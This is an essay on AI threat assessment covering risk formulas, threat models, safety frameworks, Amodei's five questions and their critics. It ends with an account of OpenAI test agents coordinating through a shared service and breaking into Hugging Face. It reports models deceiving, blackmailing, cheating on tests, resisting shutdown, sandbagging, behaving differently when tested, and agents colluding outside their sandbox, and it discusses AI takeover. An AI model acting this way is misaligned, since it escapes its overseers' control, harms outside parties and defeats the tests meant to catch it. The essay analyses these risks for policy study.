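# Judging whether an AI capability is dangerous: questions about actors, intent, military reach and misuse

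## Actors, intent and capability

Threat assessment for artificial intelligence means working out who could cause serious harm with a capable AI system, and how. Developers do it before they release a model, governments do it as part of national security, and outside researchers do it partly to check the assessments of developers and governments. Most of the methods come from older fields, including military intelligence, counter-terrorism and safety engineering. So do the basic questions: who controls the capability, what do they want, and what could they do with it? Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, set out a well-known list of such questions in January 2026.

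An *actor* is whoever directs a capability, whether a person, a group, a company, a state or possibly the AI system itself. *Intent* is what the actor is trying to achieve, as far as the evidence shows. *Capability* is what the actor can do with the system, given their access, their resources and the defences they face. A model's test score therefore measures only part of its user's capability. A group with money, a laboratory and an unguarded target can do more with the same model than a teenager with a laptop attacking a well-defended bank.

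### Threat as intent times capability

The usual starting point is a 1958 article on the arms race by the American political scientist J. David Singer, who put a state's perception of threat into a roughly mathematical form:

threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Because intent and capability are multiplied, the threat is close to zero when either is close to zero. France has nuclear missiles that could destroy American cities, but planners in Washington do not treat it as a threat because they think it has almost no intent to attack. A sect that prays for the end of the world but has almost no means of causing it also scores low.

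Capability and intent are both an observer's estimates, and one estimate can affect the other. When a state buys weapons for its own safety, its neighbour raises its estimate of that state's capability and may well see the purchase as a sign of hostile intent too. Intent is harder to quantify than capability. *Mathematical modeling of the effects of "capability" and "intent"* (Saperstein, 1994) describes models that use the relationship between two nations, ranging from friendship to hostility, as a proxy for intent. Modellers can calculate with this proxy, but a government on friendly terms can still be planning an attack.

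*Converging Risks* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists study of AI and global security, uses essentially the same formula, written as threat = intent × capability. It drops the word "estimated", but the worry behind that word remains because outsiders cannot inspect an AI system the way they can count missile silos in a satellite photograph. Some states and firms overstate what their systems do, to deter rivals or attract investors, while others hide what theirs do. In a crisis, a government may act on the worst case even if the rival's system barely works.

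AI clearly increases an actor's capability, because one operator can run more operations at once, sift more data and tailor each message to its target. It also makes intent less clear. When officials delegate a decision to a system, or rely on its ranking of options, the result may not match what any of them wanted, and a rival has to infer a purpose from the behaviour.

Analysts disagree about whether an AI system can itself be the actor. Those who see AI as a powerful but normal technology, comparable to electricity, regard humans as the actors and AI as an amplifier. Those who expect increasingly autonomous systems worry about *misalignment*, a system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend. They argue that this can be a problem even without malice, because a system with almost any ambitious goal does better if it keeps running, holds more resources and meets less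 interference. Systems with quite different goals may therefore take the same intermediate steps. The Federation of American Scientists points to controlled experiments in which models manipulated the conditions of a test or resisted shutdown. It also reports critics' serious objection that many of these set-ups were artificial or came close to prompting the behaviour, and that a model that can act this way under special conditions may not be likely to do so in ordinary use.

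A *rogue actor*, by contrast, is a person or group of people outside legitimate authority that wants to cause destruction, such as a terrorist group. Because the definition already includes intent, the analyst mainly has to assess capability. The situation is closer to the reverse for a possibly misaligned system, since developers can test its skills extensively and still disagree about what goals it has, if any.

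### From threat to risk

A threat does harm only where it meets a weakness, and harms differ in size. Risk analysts therefore put threat inside a wider formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Vulnerability covers the weak points that let a threat through, and consequence covers the damage that follows. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of polio, where mass vaccination sharply reduced people's vulnerability and therefore the risk, although the virus still exists. The formula is useful in practice because it identifies threat, vulnerability and consequence as three things a defender can try to reduce.

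In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) describe and then criticize a formula that defines risk as the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, times the consequence of success. For example, if an attack on a chemical plant has a 10% chance of happening this year, would have a 50% chance of succeeding if it happened, and would kill 1,000 people if it succeeded, the risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 50 expected deaths.

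Dividing risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence works well for floods. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) traces the method to nineteenth-century forecasts for the Thames. The threat is how often the river reaches a given flow, the vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails at that flow, and the consequence is the damage behind the levee. Engineers can estimate all three from records and physics, and the river's flow does not depend on where the levee is weakest.

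Terrorists consider a target's vulnerability when deciding whether to attack it. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised the formula for failing to adjust for correlations among its factors, among other faults. At the time, the US Department of Homeland Security relied on methods of this kind to decide which infrastructure to protect.

An invented case shows how much that can matter. Suppose that at a fuel depot threat and vulnerability are either both 1 or both 0, with equal chance, perhaps because the attackers turn up exactly when the guards are away. Half the time the product is 1 and half the time it is 0, so its true average is 0.5. An analyst who averages each factor first gets 0.5 and 0.5, multiplies them, and arrives at 0.25. In general

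average of (T × V) = average of T × average of V + covariance of T and V

where the covariance measures how far the two move together. At the depot it is 0.25, and the simple product leaves it out. If the attackers came only when the guards were on duty, the true average would be 0 and the simple product would still come to 0.25.

The simple product can also reverse the order of priorities. If threat and vulnerability at a harbour each average 0.6 and vary independently, the harbour's true score and simple product are both 0.36. Going by the simple product, the harbour should get protection before the depot (0.25), but the depot is more dangerous, with a true score of 0.5. The possibility of reversed rankings is a main criticism in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011), a reply to a defender of the formula.

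Better experts do not solve the problem if attackers respond to the estimates. Brown and Cox imagine a panel that ranks five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking makes it wrong by choosing the third attack, because the defender will have prepared for the top two and the bottom two seem unlikely to work.

Their longer example concerns an attacker with two plans, A with a 30% chance of success and B with a 60% chance. Without extra defences, success with either would kill a million people. The defender can protect B's target heavily, which saves 900,000 of those lives if B succeeds, or protect both targets lightly, which saves 800,000 whichever plan succeeds. The defender expects the attacker to choose B, the likelier plan, and so protects B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, he will try A in the 40% of cases where B would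 fail. Heavy protection for B then saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while light protection for both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The defender had the right success rates but chose the worse defence by ignoring what the attacker could learn.

Brown and Cox were not writing about AI, but their argument applies fairly directly, because a good AI research assistant changes what an attacker can learn before committing to an attack. Testing an AI system can raise a similar problem. The Federation of American Scientists mentions models that recognise when someone is testing them, and a risk estimate from such a test may be unreliable for the same reason as a ranking that the attacker has read.

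The National Research Council kept the formula's three factors as headings but rejected simply multiplying them to assess terrorism risk. The committee wrote that analysts could in principle capture the links between the factors by estimating conditional probabilities and multiplying those, but could not so simply represent feedbacks, in which a choice that affects one factor changes the others. The Federation of American Scientists, which cites Cox, also presents the product as a heuristic. Defenders of the formula, quoted by Brown and Cox, call expected consequences a useful first-order indicator. The counter-examples prove that the formula's rankings can be wrong, not that they usually are, but Brown and Cox answer that nobody has shown the framework to do better than chance. AI has a short record of serious incidents and the systems keep changing, so the three factors seem safer as a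 list of things to ask about than as numbers to multiply.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is an explicit account of who could cause a harm, why, by what steps, and what capability each step needs. The table lists these parts in order, using the example of an invented criminal group that wants to extort money from a hospital.

| Part | Question | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who directs the capability? | A criminal group of five people |
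| Goal | What does the actor want? | A ransom payment |
| Path | Which steps lead to the harm? | Get into the network, spread through it, encrypt the records, collect the money |
| Capability at each step | What must the actor be able to do? | Find a software flaw, evade monitoring, write reliable code, launder the payment |
| Bottleneck | Which step stops most attempts? | Spreading through the network without detection |
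| Evidence | What shows whether the actor can pass it? | Tests of the model on replica networks, records of past attacks |
| Threshold | Which result calls for action? | The model spreads through a realistic network unaided |

The bottleneck deserves the most attention. Suppose the group has a 90% chance of getting in, a 5% chance of then spreading undetected, an 80% chance of encrypting the records after that, and a 90% chance of collecting. Its chance of completing all four steps is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 3.2%. An AI system that makes entry certain raises this to only 3.6%. If the system instead raises the chance of spreading undetected from 5% to 25%, the overall chance rises fivefold, to 16.2%.

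The difference between those totals and the original 3.2% is a simple measure of *uplift*, which is how much more an actor achieves with the AI system than with the tools it would otherwise have. A model that fluently explains what is in any textbook may impress a tester but give an attacker little uplift, because the attacker could use the textbook instead.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses a sparser scheme from safety engineering: hazard, event and consequence. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin counts the capability as the hazard because it is dual-use: the same skill can serve medical research or a weapon, so it need not lead to harm. A malicious actor is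 one further condition on the way to harm.

Chin also avoids the term "threat modelling" because it implies a threat actor, and some AI harms have none. For instance, automation might put large numbers of people out of work, which might lead to political instability that nobody wanted. The rows for actor and goal then stay empty, but an analyst can still ask about the path, the evidence and the threshold.

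Evidence about intent needs particular care because it often rests on someone's judgement. The National Research Council found that threat estimates at the Department of Homeland Security depended on which terrorism experts were available. Its committee wanted the department to record the assumptions about intent and capability behind each probability, along with any dissent, and to track how well the assumptions held up over time. AI developers could follow this advice with little change.

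### Thresholds and probabilities

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or hold back a model. Developers publish these thresholds in documents usually called safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the frameworks of twelve companies, all published after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024.

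To set a threshold, a developer works backwards from a harm it wants to prevent, such as a biological attack that causes mass deaths. It identifies the steps an actor would have to take, finds the one that stops people today, and asks what a model would have to do to get them past it. Then it builds a test for that ability and decides which result will count as crossing the threshold. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2, for chemical and biological weapons, are thresholds of this kind.

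The developer should then apply an if-then rule. If the model's test result reaches a given level, the measured strength of the safeguards must also reach a given level. If the safeguards cannot, the developer should pause development or deployment until they can. Stelling and colleagues call the test result a key risk indicator and the measured strength of the safeguards a key control indicator. Both levels should rest on a risk tolerance, the maximum probability and severity of harm that the developer will accept. Without a stated tolerance, outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold is in the right place.

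Stelling and colleagues scored twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria that follow practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The totals were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company reached 25% on defining its risk tolerance. The frameworks often use words like "severe" and "acceptable" where a measurable condition is needed, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet. Several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, which would let standards fall across all the companies. The scores are limited because they grade written commitments, and a company's conduct may be better or worse than its document. The criteria also build on earlier work by one of the co-authors. But a company that adopted the best practices already present across the twelve frameworks would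 score 54%, so the low totals are not due only to an impossible standard.

Scenario-based methods try to supply the missing probabilities. The analyst lists the steps in a scenario, estimates the probability of each, multiplies them together, and then accounts for the number of actors who would try and the damage each success would do. In the hospital case, if 20 groups each make one attempt a year, a 3.2% chance of success yields about 0.65 successful attacks a year, and a 16.2% chance yields about 3.2. A developer that has said it will tolerate at most one successful attack a year would then know that the stronger model needs safeguards.

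Cox's point about correlation also applies here. If half the groups can manage both of two hard steps and the other half can manage neither, each step has an average success rate of 50%. Multiplying those averages gives 25%, but half the groups get through. In real groups, skill at one step probably goes with skill at others too, so multiplying averages will tend to give too low a figure. Estimating each step only for groups that have passed the one before corrects this. For a rare kind of attack, though, there may be very few such groups to learn from, and the final figure can look much more precise than it is.

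### Judging by capability alone

Capability thresholds do not depend on the user's intent. The developer tests what a model can do and sets safeguards to match, whoever the user is. There is a case for always treating AI this way.

An AI system's intent is hard to determine. Even developers struggle to interpret the internal workings of large models, and good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. Intent can also change while capability stays the same. A thief can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), a company can change owners, and a government can lose an election. Someone can also retrain the model, so a harmless system may serve a different purpose a month later with its skills intact. An assessment based on the original owner's good intentions would then be worthless, while one based on capability would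 still hold.

Homeland security offers a modest precedent. According to the National Research Council, the US disaster agency FEMA kept threat as a factor in some of its grant programmes but cut its weight from 0.20 to 0.10, so that the agency's priorities would depend less on assumptions about what terrorists might do.

One objection to judging by capability alone is that it makes every powerful tool a threat. In Singer's formula, which multiplies capability by intent, it means setting intent at 1 for everybody. France then ranks as a greater threat than any hostile state without nuclear weapons, and a biology model in a vaccine laboratory ranks the same as that model in a terrorist's hands. Such a ranking is little help to a defender with a limited budget. Acting on it can also hinder defense, because the system that helps an attacker find a software flaw is often the one that helps an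 engineer repair it first.

Capability seems more useful for deciding when to examine a model more closely than for judging whether it is safe. A rule that ignores users' intent is reasonable for that decision because a developer does not know before release who all the users will be, but the rule does not settle whether a given deployment is safe. Stelling and colleagues list three arguments that developers use in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable: the model lacks the dangerous ability, the safeguards prevent harm even if it has the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt the harm. These correspond roughly to capability, vulnerability and intent. As models improve, the argument from inability will fail for one task after another, and developers will have to rely on safeguards or on claims about what the model is disposed to do.

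Capability tests also require some judgment about intent. Stelling and colleagues warn of "sandbagging", in which an AI system conceals a dangerous ability. A low score may then mean that the model could not do the task or that it held back. To tell the difference, a tester needs some view of what the model is trying to achieve.

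## Five questions for a national security adviser

A system's goals are also the first item on Amodei's list of concerns for a national security adviser. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he asks readers to imagine that they hold that post in a major state when, around 2027, a new country appears. Its 50 million inhabitants are each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and they can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours.

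### Powerful AI as a country

The inhabitants stand for copies of an AI model that Amodei would call *powerful AI*, a term he first defined in a 2024 essay on the benefits of AI. Such a model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, programming and writing. It has the same tools as a person working remotely: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification as a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The computers used to train it can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together.

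The size of the population is more an illustration than an estimate. Amodei spoke of 10 million people in an earlier interview, ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, and by June 2026 he was writing of 100 million. Hagens (2026) points out in *A Country of Geniuses* that 50 million is slightly more than the population of Spain. Fifty million copies working at ten times human speed would do as much thinking in a year as 500 million people, but a cell culture that needs three weeks to grow would still need three weeks. The definition allows for delays caused by the physical world or slow software. An adviser should therefore expect the country's lead to be largest in work done entirely on computers, and smaller where someone has to build or grow something.

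Amodei thought in January that powerful AI might be one or two years away and would very probably arrive within a few. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of Amodei's essay, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance that it arrives by the end of 2027 below 10%. The five questions make sense on either timetable, but they are more urgent on Amodei's.

### The questions in order

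The country's abilities stay the same throughout, and each question changes an assumption about who directs them.

| Question | Assumption about the country | Who directs it | The danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | It has goals of its own | The AI system | It takes control of the world |
| Misuse for destruction | It obeys anyone who hires it | Terrorists and other rogue actors | Killing on a huge scale |
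| Misuse for seizing power | It obeys one owner | A government, leader or company | The owner dominates everyone else |
| Economic disruption | It trades peacefully | Ordinary customers | Mass unemployment, extreme concentration of wealth |
| Indirect effects | It is peaceful and useful | Nobody in particular | Change too fast for society to absorb |

On autonomy, Amodei separates whether the country could take over from whether it would want to. He thinks it would have a "fairly good shot" if it tried. Its lack of bodies would not hold it back for long, because it could take control of self-driving cars, design robots or pay people. It is harder to say whether it would try. Developers have already seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat, which counts against the view that models will only ever do what humans ask. Amodei also objects to the opposite view, that training will inevitably produce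 systems that seek power, because he thinks its proponents treat a vague conceptual argument as proof. He thinks training is unpredictable enough to give some models strange and persistent aims, a few of which could be dangerous. A model might imitate stories about machines that rebel, take a moral idea to a murderous extreme, or decide that it is playing a video game won by eliminating the other players.

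Amodei answers the objection that such experiments are artificial by arguing that ordinary training may set similar traps without anybody noticing. In one experiment that used real training environments, Anthropic's model Claude cheated after its developers had told it not to, apparently concluded that it was a bad person, and then misbehaved in other ways. He warns that good AI systems may not keep bad ones in check, because companies train their systems in similar ways and the systems may fail together. He also puts little trust in tests before release. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its tests as tests, and when researchers altered a model internally so that it believed nobody was testing it, it behaved worse. Amodei concludes that misalignment is a real risk, though not inevitable or even, from first principles, probable. He wants developers to shape a model's character in training,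 look inside it for warning signs, monitor it in use and publish what they find.

For the second question he assumes that the country obeys and that anyone can hire from it. His fear depends on a negative correlation between the skill to release a plague and the wish to do it. The people who could release one today are mostly trained biologists with good careers, and hardly any of them want to, while the people who want to mostly lack the skill. An invented example shows how much protection this gives. In a population of 100 million, suppose 10,000 people have the skill and 1,000 have the wish. If the two were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.1. If skilled people were only a tenth as likely as others to have the wish, it would be about 0.01. If an AI system gave everybody the skill, the number would be 1,000.

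Amodei considers biology the worst case because an infectious agent spreads by itself, while the defence has to reach huge numbers of people quickly. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling an attacker's likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He thinks the best objection is that violent people may not want to use a slow, indiscriminate weapon that could infect them too. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but over a few years and millions of people he sees a serious risk of a major attack. He wants companies to stop their models from helping attackers, DNA suppliers to screen their orders, and governments to prepare for outbreaks. In January he ranked cyberattacks lower, since they kill fewer people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

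In the third question, the whole country has one owner. Amodei is probably more worried about this than about rogue users, so the order of his questions is not a ranking. The adviser also has to watch different people. Small groups can destroy things when attack is much easier than defence, but seizing power requires being stronger than everyone else, so the most likely candidates are already strong. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and AI companies, which he finds "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one.

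Such an owner could use swarms of armed drones, surveillance of every conversation, propaganda fitted to each person, and strategic advice better than any human's. Nuclear weapons might not deter the owner. The AI system might locate submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches, or the owner might win through surveillance and propaganda without giving its victims a clear moment to respond. Amodei would deny China advanced chips and arm democracies with AI, but forbid them to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.

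The fourth question also assumes there is no hostile owner. Amodei forecasts heavy losses of entry-level office jobs and worries separately about concentrated wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American GDP in his day. The same share now would be $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote. Amodei argues that democracy depends partly on the economy needing most people's work, and that people whose work is not needed will find it harder to influence a government. He favours progressive taxation and regards most other remedies as ways to gain time.

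The fifth question is what could still go wrong if everyone had dealt with the other four. Amodei thinks a century of scientific progress might then fit into a decade, and he gives three examples of the trouble this could bring. First, biologists might learn to greatly lengthen life or raise human intelligence, and attempts to raise intelligence could leave people unstable or hungry for power. Second, AI might make people's lives worse through normal business and free choice. An AI system might invent a religion and convert millions. People might become addicted to interacting with AI, or they might let it tell them what to do and say at every moment and lead pleasant lives without freedom or pride. Third, people may lose their sense of purpose once machines do everything better, although he thinks purpose does not depend on being the best at something.

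His answer is mainly a hope that trustworthy AI will help people foresee such problems. An adviser could do little with that, because there is no actor to watch or path to block. The category is still worth having because, as Chin said, some harms have no threat actor.

### What the order separates and what it hides

Changing one assumption at a time is a sensible way to match remedies to dangers. Teaching a system to obey removes the danger in the first question but worsens those in the second and third, because an obedient system also obeys terrorists and dictators. Filters that refuse dangerous requests stop customers from misusing a system, but its owner can switch them off. Even if every security measure worked perfectly, people could still lose their jobs to AI.

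The method is weaker when two assumptions fail together. Suppose a government rushes to build a system to dominate its rivals and cuts testing to save time. It may get a system with goals of its own that follows orders only as long as it needs to. Outsiders would see a state seizing power until the state lost control of the system. A race makes both the ambitious owner and the careless training more likely, so the two will tend to occur together. The Federation of American Scientists gives a related warning that the line between threat and vulnerability may blur, since weak oversight of a powerful system can turn the system itself into a threat.

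Sometimes it may hardly matter which question applies. Noah Smith, introducing Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* on his economics blog, thinks AI could kill most people by designing viruses. He suggests it might be secondary whether a lone nihilist, a doomsday cult or an AI agent released them. He is largely right for anyone making vaccines or guarding laboratories, but someone choosing between funding user checks and funding better AI training still needs to know who or what would release them.

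Amodei recognizes that the remedies can conflict. If democracies take time to build AI carefully, autocracies may overtake them. Tools for fighting autocracies can be turned on a democracy's own citizens, and overreacting to bioterrorism could lead to a surveillance state. So five answers that each look right may not make a good policy together.

### After Claude Mythos Preview

Five months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that the risks were "clearly here". His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. He said its skill at cyberattack showed that such systems could disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security. He thought biological risks might soon follow and serious autonomy risks might not be far behind. Cyber risks, which he had ranked below biological ones in January, had therefore arrived first. That is fairly good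 evidence that AI abilities can appear quickly, but weaker evidence about biology, where an attacker also has to do laboratory work.

The biggest change was in what he wanted governments to do. In January he had asked mainly for laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results. In June he proposed binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Independent testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only on those four grounds, with protections against political favouritism. He added that the most powerful systems might one day be more like nuclear material than aircraft, and need stricter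 rules.

These tests address the first two questions. No test of a model can show whether its owner will abuse it, so Amodei relied on law and institutions to guard against a seizure of power. He wanted people facing government action to have AI at least as capable as the government's, and he wanted to stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk from private companies. He now wrote that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of the technology. He also described the international stakes more starkly, comparing a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. He argued that democracies should form a coalition that shares chips among its members, denies them to outsiders and admits any country that meets its standards.

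In January, Amodei had also called it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or even slow it substantially. By September, he was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face that summer. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, from the news site Common Dreams, describes his proposals of 30 November 2026. They include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", while two members of Congress were promoting a bill to ban superintelligent AI altogether.

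### Why stop at genius?

Zvi thinks Amodei's January essay understates the danger of losing control. He objects that Amodei writes of "autonomy risks" instead of saying that AI systems might take over and everyone might die, which makes the danger easier to dismiss for readers who would rather not listen. Zvi also relays a complaint about the burden of proof from Harlan Stewart, another critic. In 2023 Anthropic said it should act as though the situation might be very dangerous until it had sufficient evidence otherwise, but by 2026 Amodei wanted stronger evidence of imminent danger before taking much more significant action.

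Zvi's larger objection is to picturing the AI systems as a country. He argues that fifty million geniuses would not stay at the same level for years, because they would build better AI, which would build better AI again. They would also quickly solve robotics. An adviser who asks how such a country would behave over several years is therefore asking about a period after the point of no return. The economic question also changes, because even in peaceful trade the AI systems would gain a growing share of resources, and Zvi worries more about that than about which humans get rich.

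Amodei did discuss self-improvement in January, when he wrote that AI might be one or two years from building its successor without human help. He feared that whoever led in AI could keep widening the lead. But he used the point mostly to argue about rivalry between states, and hardly at all in his answers on autonomy and jobs, where Zvi's criticism seems right. By June automated research was one of his four areas for testing, and by September it was his first reason for slowing down. The fixed country of 50 million geniuses is still useful as a minimum case. An adviser who already finds it alarming does not need to assume self-improvement as well, which is also the hardest part to predict.

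### Is there a country at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposite objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they also published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species with its own plans. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

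On this view, the country analogy is wrong because it treats a product as a population. Millions of copies working for different customers have no government, common purpose or borders. Their actions depend on the companies that deploy them and the staff who supervise them. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between advances in AI methods, the building of applications and their adoption, which happen on different timescales, and they expect the full economic and social effects to take decades. They would make society more resilient and try to reduce uncertainty. They argue that drastic measures against a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

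Amodei concedes that the analogy is imperfect, because his geniuses could be anything from obedient to alien. He also accepts that many firms will adopt AI slowly, but thinks this only gives people more time. His best evidence that the copies form a unit is their common training. Citizens of a real country grow up in different families, whereas copies of one model share any flaw their training left in them, so they could all misbehave in the same way without a government to organise them.

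The argument from slow adoption is strong for jobs but weaker for attacks. An employer has to reorganise its offices before AI replaces many of its workers, but a criminal needs only one working copy of the AI and one unprotected target. Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss misuse, and their emphasis on resilience suits it because stronger defences help regardless of who attacks.

### Rivalry between states

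A national security adviser works for one state, so the thought experiment includes a rival before Amodei gives any evidence about China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. Winning a war also takes factories, energy, minerals, engineers and allies, so a slightly better model is not enough. He also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, and why anyone should assume that Americans would still control an AI powerful enough to make those other things irrelevant.

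The question about China's reaction is particularly awkward because, as with Singer's formula, rivals may see drones and chip controls as a threat even when they are meant for self-defence. Zvi supports the chip controls but thinks an aggressively adversarial framing is unlikely to end well. He says that someone asked which country is most likely to use AI to impose its will on others would presumably name the United States.

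In the interview *We are near the end of the exponential*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why China and America could not both have a country of geniuses. Amodei's January essay gives one reply, that a balance of power might prevent conquest, but each government could still use AI to repress its own people. He also argues that if democracies stopped developing AI, authoritarian states would continue. His September plan includes an attempt at global coordination, but on the condition that no slowdown lets Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises it. This position is coherent but unlikely to appeal to Beijing.

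### The author's interest

Amodei also sells the technology he is warning about. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that by the time of his September essay, Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus, the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. The claim that a company's product will be worth more than an army may appeal to investors. Strict tests can burden Anthropic's competitors, and chip controls hold back its Chinese ones. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit itself.

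He can cite some sacrifices Anthropic has made for safety. The filters that block biological weapons requests account for nearly 5% of the cost of running some of its models, and he says the company delayed work on its next model by at least six weeks for security and alignment. The transparency laws he supported in California and New York exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million, so they do not burden small competitors.

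Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees the opposite pressure on Amodei, to believe that AI can be made safe enough. Anthropic competes at the frontier to set a good example, and that strategy makes sense only if careful engineering can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. His position may therefore tempt him both to exaggerate what AI can do and to underestimate how hard it is to control. Outsiders can check his claims about tests and incidents, but the strategy depends on his forecasts and his confidence that Anthropic can build the technology safely, which they can't check.

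### Why analysts choose different actors

Zvi and the two authors of *AI as Normal Technology* can look at the same model and disagree about whether it is an actor at all. The Federation of American Scientists explains such disputes by describing three views of AI. (The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, funded its study.)

In the "mirage" view, AI is mostly hype, and the actors are the people who sell, fund and buy it. Supporters of this view compare AI with cryptocurrencies and with earlier AI booms that ended in disappointment, and they worry about fraud, wasted investment and systems that do not work. They would tell the adviser that the country does not exist and that the claim is a sales pitch. The "normal technology" view treats a person or organisation together with its AI as the actor, for example an army that has rebuilt its planning around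 a model. Analysts who hold this view would concentrate on misuse, abuse by governments and uneven economic change. In the "autonomous power" view, the system may become an actor itself, and supporters usually compare it with biological evolution or an unfamiliar intelligence. For them, the question about the country's own goals comes first. The Federation cites Amodei's essays among its examples of this view.

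Better data will not easily settle the disagreement, because the groups look at different things. One analyst follows test scores while another studies failed government purchases, and both may be right about what they see. AI's abilities are also uneven, so a jump in test scores may not carry over to real work, and a failed deployment does not prove that progress has stopped. Even the word "safety" can mean preventing accidents, stopping attackers or controlling a system with aims of its own.

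The Federation suggests asking of any proposal whom it treats as the actor, which evidence and comparisons it relies on, what risk it addresses, what would change its supporters' minds, and whether that evidence will arrive in time. Amodei's questions differ rather sharply on the last point. Large job losses will probably show up in employment figures while governments can still respond. Conclusive evidence that an AI system wants to take over might come only when it tries, so analysts of autonomy have to learn what they can from smaller incidents.

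## Intent: the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

One of those smaller incidents is unusually well documented. In July 2026, several hundred AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI researchers. OpenAI was testing the agents at the time and had not asked them to do anything like this. An agent here is a copy of a model that works through a task on its own, over many steps, using tools such as a command line.

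OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an independent account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text.

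### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent has to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag, which proves that it got in. Under their instructions, agents would fail if they used any other method. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it had switched off the filters that stop its public models from attacking software. It ran the agents in closed environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet.

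Many of the tasks were broken. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the named flaw cannot be used to get the flag in 30 to 40% of the programs, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

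### From a message board to an attack

From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, but they all shared an internal service for installing software. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found that it could leave short notes on the service, and asked for help that way. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the service as a message board and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files.

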